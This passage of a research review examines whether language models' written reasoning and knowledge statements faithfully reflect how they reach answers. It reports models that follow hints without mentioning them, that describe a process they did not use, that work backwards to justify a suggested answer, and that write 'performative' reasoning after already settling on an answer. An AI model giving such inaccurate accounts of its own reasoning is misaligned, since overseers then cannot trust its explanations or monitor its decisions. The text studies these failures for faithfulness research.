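The models may have used their reasoning despite these low scores. As the researchers explain, a model may read the text in an early layer and move the information to other positions, where later patches would miss it. Averaging over all layers also gives a low score to a model that uses the text in only a few of them. The questions also differed. StrategyQA asks about real facts that Qwen3-4B may have stored, but it had no stored facts about the made-up names. Both results could therefore be right about the same model.

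*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also found variation within a single test. It added hints to questions from OpenBookQA and StrategyQA and estimated how much of each hint's effect passed through the model's written reasoning. For Llama-3.3-70B, a clear part of one kind of hint's effect passed through the reasoning on both tests, and this part was sometimes larger than the part that bypassed it. For another kind of hint, the part that bypassed the reasoning was usually larger.

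A model might also respond differently to a statement that appears to come from a user than to one it seems to have written itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) therefore inserts text at the start of the model's reasoning and lets the model continue from there. The question stays the same, so any systematic change in the answer must come from the inserted text.

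### When the answering step follows a false statement

A model can also rely too much on the knowledge it states. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested this by giving each model two passages about a question, one from Wikipedia and one the model had written from memory. It used only questions for which exactly one of the passages led to the right answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91.3% correctly when that passage was its own, but only 17.7% when it was the Wikipedia passage. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models also strongly favoured their own passages.

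The researchers also asked the models to answer without any passage. When this answer, the one from the model's own passage and the one from Wikipedia all differed, GPT-3.5 chose the answer from its own passage 67.8% of the time, the one from Wikipedia 12.9%, and the one it had given without a passage 0.9%.

This is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 gives up what it knows when it reads something else. The Wikipedia passage led to the right answer in all these cases, so the direct answer was normally wrong as well. The researchers also kept only questions where the model's answer after reading each passage appeared in that passage, which favours cases where models follow the text. The *MisleadQA* results are better evidence that false text makes models abandon correct knowledge, because they cover only questions that the models could answer correctly on their own.

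The GPT-3.5 result also shows that a model's stored knowledge can produce more than one answer. The model's direct answer conflicted with the passage it generated, although both came from the same weights. A knowledge statement can therefore conflict with the answer the model would otherwise have given, even when nobody has altered the statement.

Models seem to prefer their own passages partly for reasons unrelated to truth. On TriviaQA, the generated passages shared about twice as many words with the question as the Wikipedia passages did. They were also complete, while the retrieval system had cut the Wikipedia text at a fixed length. When the researchers generated longer passages and cut them to that length, GPT-3.5's preference for them on Natural Questions fell from about 7:1 to about 3:1. A knowledge statement is also complete and written for the question, so a false one may influence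 the answer just as much, although the generated passages were about 100 words long.

More recent work finds that models resist false text better when they know a fact well. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) studied five models in situations where both a stored answer and a conflicting text could influence the response, for example because the model had already committed to its own answer. Llama followed the text 84.6% of the time for the facts it was least certain of, and still did so 53.8% of the time for those it was most certain of.

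*IRB* (2026) found that reasoning models kept to correct stored knowledge more reliably than other models when retrieved text was bad. But they wrote less reasoning when they were given retrieved text, which may give them less chance to notice errors in it.

### Why a strong influence is not enough

A system that followed every statement would get a perfect score on the contrary-statement test, but false statements could lead it to wrong answers. If a quarter of its statements were false, as in the ratings of Rainier, and each false one supported a wrong option, its accuracy could not exceed 75%, even if it could have answered every question correctly without any statements.

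A statement can also determine an answer without giving a reason for it. If the stated knowledge were "An anemometer measures air pressure", a model would probably choose air pressure, and changing the last two words would probably change its answer. The test would show that the answer depends strongly on the statement, even though the statement is false and merely states the answer.

Sometimes people want a system to follow whatever facts it is given. Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, built one that looks up facts in a separate store, which people can edit without retraining the model. They replaced the facts for up to 356 of 1,000 test examples with false versions, and the system still performed well when answers were scored against the edited store. This is useful for updating an outdated fact, but a mistaken or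 malicious edit would change the answers just as easily. The answers did not always rest on the store, however. In a separate analysis, another model judged that retrieved facts fully supported 48% of the answers before reinforcement learning and 55% after it.

A system that rejects false statements will be right more often, but then its answer depends on knowledge that the statement doesn't contain. The system can still show that knowledge to the reader. When GPT-4 rejected altered steps in a mathematics problem, it wrote out correct ones, which a reader could check. A system that writes one short statement and then picks an option has no place to record that it rejected the statement, so a reader would see a false statement followed by a right answer, with no explanation of the mismatch.

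## Was the answer settled before the knowledge was stated, and what is left unsaid?

A model may settle on its answer before it writes the knowledge statement, even though the statement appears first. Rainier and Crystal both see the answer options while they write their statements. When asked "What comes from cows?", a model could lean towards "nutritious fluid" on reading the options, then write "Cows produce milk" because that sentence fits. If it had leaned towards pork, it might have written "Farmers raise cows for meat." Researchers call this post-hoc (after-the-fact) rationalisation. Rajani and colleagues had used "rationalisation" for explanations by a model that had seen the correct answer, but a model can also rationalise an answer it has picked itself.

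Training may encourage a model to settle on an answer before stating the knowledge, because Rainier or Crystal could earn its reward by guessing the right option and then writing a sentence to support it.

A statement written to suit an answer the model already favors can still affect that answer. Suppose Crystal initially gives "nutritious fluid" a probability of 55% and writes "Cows produce milk" to suit it. With that sentence in context, the probability rises to 95% when Crystal answers. Replacing the sentence with a contrary one would show that the answer depends on the text, but it wouldn't show that the initial leaning determined which statement Crystal wrote. A reader who treats the statement as independent support for the answer counts that leaning twice.

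The statement might also accurately explain the answer, even though the model was already leaning towards that answer before it wrote the statement. If the model leaned towards "nutritious fluid" because its weights connect cows with milk, then "Cows produce milk" correctly describes the basis for the answer.

In other cases the account is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigonometry problem whose prompt included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that used a value of 0.8 and ended in 4, so a reader would assume it had used the 0.8 to get the 4. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get the 0.8.

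### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers to predict something, such as the model's final answer. If a probe succeeds using only the numbers from the end of the prompt, the information it needs was present before the model wrote anything.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* applied probes to its five small models on four yes-or-no tasks. For 500 training questions per task, the researchers recorded the model's internal state just before it began to reason. They averaged the states that led to "yes" and those that led to "no", and took the difference:

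w = μ_yes − μ_no

They then scored new questions by how closely the model's state pointed in the direction w. The table shows how well these scores predicted the final answers, averaged over the five models. The measure is AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | AUC of the probe | Change in accuracy from reasoning, in points |
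|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Judging claims about sport | 0.910 | +9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where the model has steps to work through. On the sport task, the closest of the four to knowledge introspection, the probes predicted most answers in advance, but reasoning raised accuracy by nine points. The reasoning may have decided the cases where the model had no strong leaning.

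While the model wrote, the researchers also added the direction w to its internal state or subtracted it. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one sport example, the model at first stated a true fact and answered correctly. After the change, it wrote "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gave the opposite answer. In other cases, it stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, much as Crystal did with the anemometer.

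The Messi example shows that a push towards an answer can make a model invent a fact to support it. But the researchers applied the push throughout the response, including at the final answer, so they can't say how much of the effect came from an early commitment. The same method rarely changed the answer when they tried it on a model trained to reason.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They applied probes at many points in the reasoning and compared the probes' predictions with those of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the text so far and asked to identify the answer reached in it. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could predict the final answer near the start, long before Gemini could identify it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level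 science questions, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved as the reasoning went on.

For 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident in one answer at the start and never fell below that level. In one of these responses, to a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. Most of it did little for accuracy, since stopping once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the model's MMLU performance and saved 68% of the tokens.

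### A predictable answer need not be a fixed one

A probe might predict a model's answer because the question makes that answer likely, even if the model has not yet worked it out. Similarly, we can predict that a competent cashier will reach the right total before the cashier has added anything up. A probe might also detect whether a claim is true, which would predict the answers of any model that is usually right.

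On the anachronism task, probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before the models reasoned, but those answers weren't fixed. When the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed 20% of answers or fewer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need their own reasoning to reach their answers.

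A model can also revise a strong early leaning by itself. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python code would output. It first leaned towards the answer that was right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. Many steps later, the model identified the question as one about Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. In this case, the written reasoning seems to have reflected a real change inside the model.

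Researchers have also used probes to predict whether outside influence will change a model's answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert had chosen A. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and kept only responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint. Before the model wrote anything, their probes predicted motivated responses with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82.

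This is better than chance but far from showing that the outcome was already decided. A probe could get such a result by detecting the model's uncertainty about the question, because an uncertain model is more easily led to change its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the switch.

They also compared their probes with GPT-5 nano, which read the whole response and judged whether the hint had caused the answer. The probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano when applied before the reasoning began, and better when applied at the end. The model's internal state therefore contained evidence of the hint's influence that GPT-5 nano didn't find in the text, although a stronger reader might have found more of it.

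### Removing a stated fact from the weights

Deleting "Cows produce milk" from a prompt leaves the fact in the model's weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such facts from the weights. They had four small models write reasoning for multiple-choice questions, with the answer options shown. For each sentence of that reasoning, they trained a copy of the model to make the sentence less likely, then asked the copy to answer the question without reasoning.

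If removing at least one sentence changes the answer, the method counts the whole explanation as faithful:

faithful = 1 if y⁽ⁱ⁾ ≠ y for some sentence i, and 0 otherwise

Here y is the original answer and y⁽ⁱ⁾ is the answer after removing sentence i. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed this test and, for comparison, how often the answer changed when the researchers put a mistake into the text without changing the weights.

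| Model | OpenBookQA: removed from weights | OpenBookQA: mistake in text | StrategyQA: removed from weights | StrategyQA: mistake in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.3 | 18.0 | 30.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.6 | 45.9 | 71.0 | 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 35.7 | 48.2 | 30.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 46.2 | 38.5 | 22.2 | 49.7 |

Inserting a mistake into the explanation tests whether the model uses the explanation when it answers. Removing the stated knowledge from the model's weights tests whether the model relies on that knowledge even when it answers without explaining first. If the model settled on its answer beforehand and then gave the real basis for it, the explanation would pass the second test but fail the first.

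Tutek and colleagues consider their percentages a lower bound. An answer may stay the same because the removal didn't work, or because the model can reach it another way. The removals were incomplete, since on average they lowered the probability of the target sentences by 19% to 72%, depending on the model and test.

The percentages might also be too high. Each sentence removed gives the answer another chance to change by accident. Removing a sentence changed up to about 5% of a model's answers to other questions in the same test. If the accidental rate were 3%, an explanation with five sentences would pass by accident 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, of the time. This is too low to account for most of the results. Answer leakage may matter more, because some sentences state the answer outright, and removing one of them removes the stated answer.

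The method also measures how much each sentence contributes to the answer. That contribution barely correlated (0.15) with how strongly people thought the sentence supported the answer. The answer therefore often doesn't depend on the sentences that look like good reasons to a reader.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

An explanation can also mislead by omission. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by arranging the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models gave detailed reasons for their wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

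In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models by putting an answer into the prompt as a hint. According to one summary, the models usually chose that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts the rate of acknowledgement in this study at well under 20%, perhaps because it summarises the various hints differently. It adds that reinforcement learning made the models' reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

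More recent models often mention a hint in their reasoning but not in the answer they give the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 responses in which 12 open reasoning models gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested.

| Where the response mentioned the hint | Share |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer text | 32.4% |
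| Only in the answer text | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The share that mentioned the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Affected responses most often mentioned the hint in both the reasoning and the answer when it was a professor's opinion (58.8%). They did so less often when the hint was information that the prompt described as improperly obtained.

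Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, so these figures can't show that a model admitted being influenced. A model might mention a professor only to disagree, and words such as "source" and "pattern" often appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with a hint. Young also didn't require that the model answer differently without the hint, so some of the responses may be mistakes that the hint didn't cause. The low share of responses with no mention of the hint anywhere therefore doesn't prove that newer models are more honest about hints than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was.

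Hints still influence small recent models. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told three of them that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain option was correct. On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested option by about the same factor whether the model had previously given that option a high or low probability. For example, a factor of two would raise a probability of 20% to 33% and one of 50% to 67%.

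For two of the models, the odds rose even when the prompt described the source as never right, which should have lowered them. Guo and colleagues didn't measure how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, but it sometimes did. For example, Qwen 3.5 2B wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

Models can leave out part of the real process even without a hint. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a table of approximate sums. When asked how it found the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits from one column to the next.

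*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. In its main experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the answers swayed by a hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. But when the researchers replaced this reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so the reasoning often affected the answer even though it omitted the hint.

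They also generated many responses to each question. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned a professor's suggestion was close to 90%. The researchers take this as evidence that the model can describe the influence but often leaves it out when it condenses its reasoning. Generating more responses hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata.

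The objection is right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But it is less reassuring for readers, who normally see one response, not 16. The numbers are also uncertain because the model that judged whether a response mentioned the hint was often wrong. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. But when the researchers repeated the ellipsis test on responses that contained no words from the hint, their conclusions held.

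### From long reasoning to a single sentence

These experiments did not test Crystal or Rainier, and the models they did test wrote several sentences or more, so the results probably carry over only in part.

An early leaning seems at least as likely to determine a one-sentence statement. Large models' answers were predictable earliest on recall questions, which resemble those in most tests of knowledge introspection. A single sentence is also too short for the kind of correction DeepSeek-R1 made on the Python question. But Crystal is much less capable than DeepSeek-R1, and Boppana and colleagues found that answers became predictable later in smaller models.

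Rainier differs from all of these models because a separate model, UnifiedQA, gives the answer. Even if Rainier has already settled on an option, UnifiedQA hasn't necessarily done so, and Rainier's preference can affect UnifiedQA's answer only through the statement. The statement may therefore rationalise Rainier's choice and still give UnifiedQA new evidence.

The hint experiments apply least directly to knowledge statements. A sentence such as "Cows produce milk" makes a claim about the world, with no place to mention that an expert suggested an option. A system that writes only such sentences would leave out nearly every hint because of its format. The omissions wouldn't make its statements false, but readers couldn't tell from them whether a hint, the order of the options or some other irrelevant feature had affected the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that hints swayed models much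 more often on CommonsenseQA than on algebra problems, so these influences may be common on the kind of questions that knowledge statements were designed for.

### Does the model hold the fact it states?

If a model writes a fact to suit an answer, it might not give the same fact when asked about it separately. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, developed a test for this, using long texts such as biographies. A model writes a text and splits it into individual claims. It then writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each question several times in a new session, without seeing the original text. Finally, it estimates how far the new answers contradict the claim and those before it. The score for a claim c is

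F(c) = 1 − average share of contradiction over the questions about c

In one example, a model gave the wrong profession for a historical figure and made up a whole biography to match. Other biographies it generated were similar, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. When asked only about the person's profession, the model gave inconsistent answers.

| Model | Biographies, often of lesser-known people | Popular topics |
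|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.927 | 0.974 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.816 | 0.959 |
| Qwen2 | 0.700 | 0.954 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.697 | 0.919 |
| Mistral | 0.679 | 0.911 |

To apply the test to knowledge introspection, a researcher would ask the model "What do cows produce?" in a new session and compare the answers with "Cows produce milk." The high scores on popular topics suggest that most statements about everyday facts would pass, and that statements about obscure people would fail more often.

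Fan, Duan and Xu's "faithfulness" score measures only whether a model's statements are consistent with each other. A model can repeat the same false claim every time, and one that can state a fact correctly may still not have used it to choose an answer. The same model also writes the questions, answers them and judges the contradictions, so its errors could affect every step.

A low score doesn't prove that the model invented the claim either. The test uses the separate answers as its measure of the model's knowledge, but models often fail to recall stored facts when asked directly, and the surrounding text may have helped the model recall this one.

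A model's internal state can also contain information that its response leaves out. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, gave seven models mathematics problems, many of which were unsolvable because of missing or contradictory information. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable in its response. The two probes relied on partly different internal signals. The second probe's signal differed more than the first's between responses that made up a solution to an unsolvable problem and responses that said there was no solution.

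Warning the models that a problem might be unsolvable also mainly affected what they said. With a strong warning, only the second probe's prediction changed in 55.2% of Gemma 4 31B's responses, and only the first probe's changed in 8.4%. However, the researchers trained the first probe on the correct classification of each problem, not on anything the model had said or done. This probe therefore shows that the internal state contains information about whether a problem is solvable, but not that the model could use it.

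## Can a system be built so that its answer must depend on the stated knowledge?

An answering step that receives both the question and the knowledge statement can still answer from information learned in training, without using the statement. The simplest way to prevent this is to hide the question, so that the answer comes from p(a | k) instead of p(a | q, k). For example, if the answering step receives only "Cows produce milk" and the eight options, its information about the question has to come from the statement.

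This restriction doesn't suit every question. "Cows produce milk" could accompany either the original question or "Which of these does not come from cows?", even though the two have different answers. To distinguish them, the model that writes the statement would have to include the question in it, and the question would then no longer be hidden.

A milder restriction is to make the answering step too weak to do well without the text. In 2020, Latcinnik and Berant trained a language model to generate a few words about a question, together with a simple classifier that compared those words with the options and favoured the most similar one. Such a classifier has little knowledge of its own. Because two parts trained together might develop a code that people could not understand, the researchers also penalised repetitive and unnatural text. In their tests, they reported accuracy comparable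 to that of models that answered directly.

But a weak answering step also can't finish a line of reasoning. "Cows produce milk" helps only a model that connects milk with the answer, "nutritious fluid". If the answering step judges by similarity, the most reliable text is the answer itself, and training for correct answers favours it. This is answer leakage, and it would pass any test of dependence, because changing the text would change the answer. The model that writes the text would then be making the choice, and because it has seen the question, it can choose an option without giving a reason.

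### Requiring an argument for each answer

Entailer, a system that Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark introduced in 2022, uses a capable model but requires an argument for the answer. It turns each option into a sentence, such as "Nutritious fluid comes from cows", and writes premises that should imply it. It then asks its own model whether each premise is true and whether the premises really imply the sentence. The score of an argument is the product of these judgements:

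score = (belief in each premise, multiplied together) × (belief that the premises imply the answer)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Cows produce milk" a belief of 0.95, "Milk is a nutritious fluid" 0.90 and the implication 0.90. The argument scores 0.77. For the claim that pork comes from cows, the premises might be "Cows are farm animals" (0.98) and "Pork comes from farm animals" (0.95). Both are true, but they don't imply the claim, so the implication might get only 0.10 and the argument 0.09. Under this rule, an argument whose premises are true and on topic still scores low if they don't imply the answer.

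People judged that more than 70% of Entailer's arguments clearly showed how the answer followed from the facts, and the system was about as accurate as direct answering. TeachMe, the correctable system described earlier, works similarly but was slightly less accurate than direct answering before users corrected it.

Leakage is still possible, because a premise that restates the answer implies it perfectly. The model also rates its own premises, so a bias towards one option may lead it to rate whatever supports that option as true. TeachMe did something similar in the magnet and penny example when the user corrected a fact. It kept its answer by supplying a new premise, so the answer depended on having some acceptable argument but not on the corrected fact.

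### Training the answer to follow the text

Crystal's developers did not train it to answer directly, hoping it would then rely on its statements. Other researchers explicitly trained models to rely on the statements, by showing the answering model altered ones and specifying how it should respond. In the table, k is the original statement, k′ an altered one, a the correct answer and a′ the answer that k′ supports.

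| System | With the original statement | With an altered statement |
|---|---|---|
| PINTO (2022) | Raise p(a \| q, k) | Make the model less confident |
| SCOTT (2023) | Raise p(a \| q, k) | Raise p(a′ \| q, k′) |
| FRODO (2024) | Raise p(a \| q, k) | Raise p(a′ \| q, k′), and prefer a more strongly with k than with k′ |

In PINTO, a large model with fixed weights writes the statements, and a much smaller model learns to answer with them. The researchers also train the small model to be less sure of its answer when they mask or replace words in the statements. If a statement reads "Cows produce ___", for example, the model should no longer be confident of the answer "nutritious fluid". PINTO answered more accurately than comparable small models, including on tests it hadn't trained on, and its answers depended more on the statements.

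The method could still fail, because a model could learn to lower its confidence when it sees gaps or out-of-place words without learning to use what an intact sentence means. It would then respond to damaged text but still ignore a false statement that reads fluently.

SCOTT avoids this by using fluent text that supports another option. If the statement is "Bacon comes from cows", the small model has to answer "pork", even though that is wrong. A larger model writes the statements, favouring words that become more likely when it is given the answer to support. This keeps the text specific to the answer, but probably also encourages leakage. The trained models were about as accurate as others trained on the same kind of text, and their answers were more faithful to what they wrote.

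Paul and colleagues introduced FRODO in the same paper where they measured effects on the answer that pass through the text and effects that bypass it. FRODO uses two small models. One learns to prefer correct reasoning steps to altered ones, and the other learns to change its answer when the steps change. Paul and colleagues reported that FRODO was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning and that its answers depended more on the text.

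All three systems are now of historical interest because their answering models were so small. None had to give up accuracy to make its answers depend on the stated knowledge, but this may not be true of a model with more knowledge than it states.

### When dependence costs accuracy

Greater dependence matters only when the statement and the direct answer disagree. Let s be the share of these conflicts in which the statement supports the right option, m the share in which the direct answer is right, and d the share in which the model follows the statement. If the model follows good and bad statements equally often, then

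accuracy on conflicts = d × s + (1 − d) × m

Suppose that when the statement and the model's direct answer conflict, the statement is right 60% of the time, the direct answer 30%, and neither 10%. Training that raises d, the share of conflicts in which the final answer follows the statement, from 0.4 to 0.8 then raises accuracy on these questions from 42% to 54%. If the direct answer is instead right 60% of the time and the statement 30%, the same training lowers accuracy from 48% to 36%.

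PINTO's small answering model could benefit from relying on its statements because they came from a model with much more knowledge. Llama-3-70B probably could not on most tests in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where stating knowledge lowered its accuracy. Training it to follow its statements more closely would likely have reduced its accuracy further.

The way to avoid this problem is for the model to follow only the good statements, which the formula doesn't account for. But the model can tell good statements from bad ones only by using knowledge that isn't in them, and SCOTT's training with contrary statements discourages that. Better statements would help without creating this conflict, because they raise s.

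### Rewarding sentences that a source supports

More recent methods reward the text as well as the answer. They mostly work on questions that come with documents, so a checker can compare each sentence with a source. Knowledge introspection has no such source, so these methods apply less directly to it.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied small reasoning models that answer questions about a supplied passage. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, a judge model found that the passage supported 67.4% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. But only 6% of its chains of thought had no unsupported sentences. Many of those sentences were asides, so the researchers removed sentences to find the key parts, those most relevant to the answer. Only 39% of these key parts were fully supported. For Qwen3-1.7B, the passage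 supported 92% of the answers and 53% of the key parts.

A reward for correct answers alone would therefore reinforce many unsupported sentences. To test whether this matters, the researchers took correct answers with unsupported reasoning and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported sentences. The DeepSeek model failed on 59% of these questions and Qwen on 49%. These rates probably overstate the danger, because the researchers wrote five candidate questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors. But they suggest that some of the sentences reflected real misreadings of the passage.

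Nie and colleagues score each sentence 1 if the passage supports it and −1 if it doesn't, and use these scores when the final answer is right. When it is wrong, the whole response shares the answer's reward. Their system also stops at an unsupported sentence, keeps everything before it and has the model continue again from there. If the original response earns R and the new one Rʳ, the total splits into

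shared beginning: (R + Rʳ) / 2
original continuation: −(Rʳ − R) / 2
new continuation: +(Rʳ − R) / 2

If the original response scores 0 and the new one scores 1, the shared beginning gets 0.5, and the two continuations get −0.5 and +0.5 respectively. The training signal falls on the point where the responses diverge, so the model isn't penalised for good sentences that came before a bad one.

The table gives averages for the DeepSeek model over five tests. Accuracy here is a measure of word overlap with the reference answer.

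| Training | Answers the passage supports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on the final answer | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| An earlier method that averages the sentence scores | 69.5 | 54.2 |
| Sentence rewards with new continuations | 79.8 | 62.3 |

Training on the final answer made answers better supported but less accurate. This is possible because an answer can repeat something from the passage that doesn't answer the question. The new method did best on both measures, beating the best earlier result by 8.1 points in accuracy and 2.5 points in support.

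The support scores don't measure whether the model uses the stated knowledge to answer. A model could score well by writing sentences that agree with the passage and then basing its answer on something else. It could do this easily by copying the passage, and the researchers did add a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking.

A chain of supported sentences can also be irrelevant to the question. "Cows have four legs" might be in the passage, but it doesn't help to show what comes from cows. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking each step against the evidence the question requires. (The method of Nie and colleagues has the same name.) When a response does better than others to the same question, steps that rest on the required evidence get full credit and other steps get a fraction α. When a response does worse, unsupported steps take the full penalty and supported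 ones take only the fraction α, so a correct start to a failed response loses little.

Their reward for the final answer also makes refusal an option. Let x₀ be the share of questions the model got right before training and y₀ the share it got wrong by giving a false answer. Then

reward = +y₀ for a correct response, 0 for an unnecessary refusal, −x₀ for a false answer

When the documents contain the answer, a guess with probability p of being right pays off on average if p × y₀ is greater than (1 − p) × x₀, or

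p > x₀ / (x₀ + y₀)

A model that initially answered 40% of questions correctly and 50% falsely should answer whenever it is more than 44% sure. One that initially answered 80% correctly and 10% falsely should answer only when it is at least 89% sure. The reward therefore encourages weak models to answer more often and strong ones to guess less.

On three tests that require combining facts, this method reduced false answers by 4.7 points and increased correct ones by 1.6 points compared with earlier reinforcement learning methods. The share of supported steps rose by 31.1% on these tests, but by only 6.5% on unfamiliar ones.

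Gui and colleagues aim to make the knowledge a response uses match the evidence it needs. In practice, "uses" means that the knowledge appears in the text. In their theory, they assume that a response covering all the evidence will reach the right answer and that a response confined to the evidence won't give a false answer. They found that these assumptions held in more than 80% of cases. That is a good rate for a training method, but a response could still state the right evidence and ignore it. The method also needs someone to specify the evidence in advance, which nobody has done for a question about cows.

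### Checking the links between the steps

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing whether a model uses the knowledge it states. They studied models that search for information in several rounds and write down their thoughts between searches. For each response, they checked whether the thoughts justified the next search, whether they took account of what the search had found, and whether the answer followed from the last thought.

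Models trained only to answer correctly had uneven results. In Search-R1, a well-known example, a judge model found that only 56% of the thoughts on HotpotQA properly used the retrieved text. The searches followed from the thoughts much more often, at 82%.

Two versions of Search-R1 show how little accuracy reveals about these links. On Natural Questions, the standard version answered 48.0% of questions correctly and a version labelled "Format" answered 48.8%, but the answer appeared in the last thought 80.8% of the time for the standard version and only 3.2% for "Format". Someone reading the "Format" version's thoughts would almost never have found the basis for its answers there.

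The researchers then built these checks into the reward. Compared with Search-R1, the resulting system, VERITAS, improved the use of retrieved text by about 14% and the link from the last thought to the answer by about 7.7%, and it was also more accurate.

These are still checks on what the text contains. To measure the link between the last thought and the answer, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the thought implies the answer and, separately, whether the answer's words appear in the thought. Answer leakage passes both tests, so a model that writes "The answer is milk" and then answers "milk" has a perfect link, whatever led it to that answer. The two tests also often produce different results. For Search-R1 on HotpotQA, their results matched in only 68% of cases.

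### Answering from a store of facts

The editable system built by Noonan and colleagues is designed so that its answers depend on stored facts. A single model first reads documents and writes a store of facts as triples, such as (Lionel Messi, football club, Inter Miami). It later answers questions without the documents, by looking up facts in that store. During training, the model writes four versions of the store for each question and answers the question eight times with each version. The reward for a store is the average score of its eight answers, so the model is rewarded for writing facts only if they lead to good answers.

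The model first had to learn to use the store. When the researchers started with reinforcement learning, it soon stopped looking facts up and answered from its own weights. The reward for correct answers did not prevent this bypass, which designers of such systems worry about, but training the model to imitate about 6,000 worked examples beforehand did.

To test how much the answers then depended on the store, the researchers kept the smaller model (1.7 billion parameters) fixed and gave it stores from other systems. Its average accuracy over three tests fell from 35.6% to 26.2% with one replacement and 24.6% with another, and rose to 37.2% with a store written by Gemini. These swaps changed all the stated knowledge at once, and they show that the answers depended on it substantially. The dependence was not complete, however. In a separate analysis of the 4-billion-parameter model, a judge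 found that 16.8% of answers had no basis in the facts looked up, even when the source documents supported all of those facts.

The larger model was modestly less accurate, averaging 46.6% over four tests, compared with 49.0% for a version of Search-R1 that searched the documents themselves. With neither method, the same model scored 11.5%.

The reward did not require the facts to be true, and unsupported facts became more common during reinforcement learning. After the larger model had learned from examples, a judge found that the source documents didn't support 1.5% of the facts in its stores. After reinforcement learning, the figure was 6.2%, and the stores had nearly doubled in size. The share of responses that looked up at least one unsupported fact rose from 9.3% to 42.0%.

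Noonan and colleagues deleted the unsupported facts to test whether they had been raising the reward, for example by including a guess at the answer. Accuracy on 1,000 HotpotQA questions rose from 41.2% to 43.6% for the larger model and from 36.2% to 38.4% for the smaller one, so the unsupported facts had mostly been lowering accuracy. The judge had also rejected true facts that the documents didn't contain, but removing these along with the false ones did not reduce it.

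This fits the formula for conflicts, because deleting bad facts improves the information the model follows. A system without source documents would need another way to find bad facts.

The four recent systems reward different things, and none of them directly rewards truth.

| System | Correct answer | Support from a source | Effect of the text on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Rewarded | Rewarded for each sentence | Not rewarded |
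| Gui and colleagues | Rewarded, with credit for justified refusals | Rewarded, if it is the evidence the question needs | Not rewarded |
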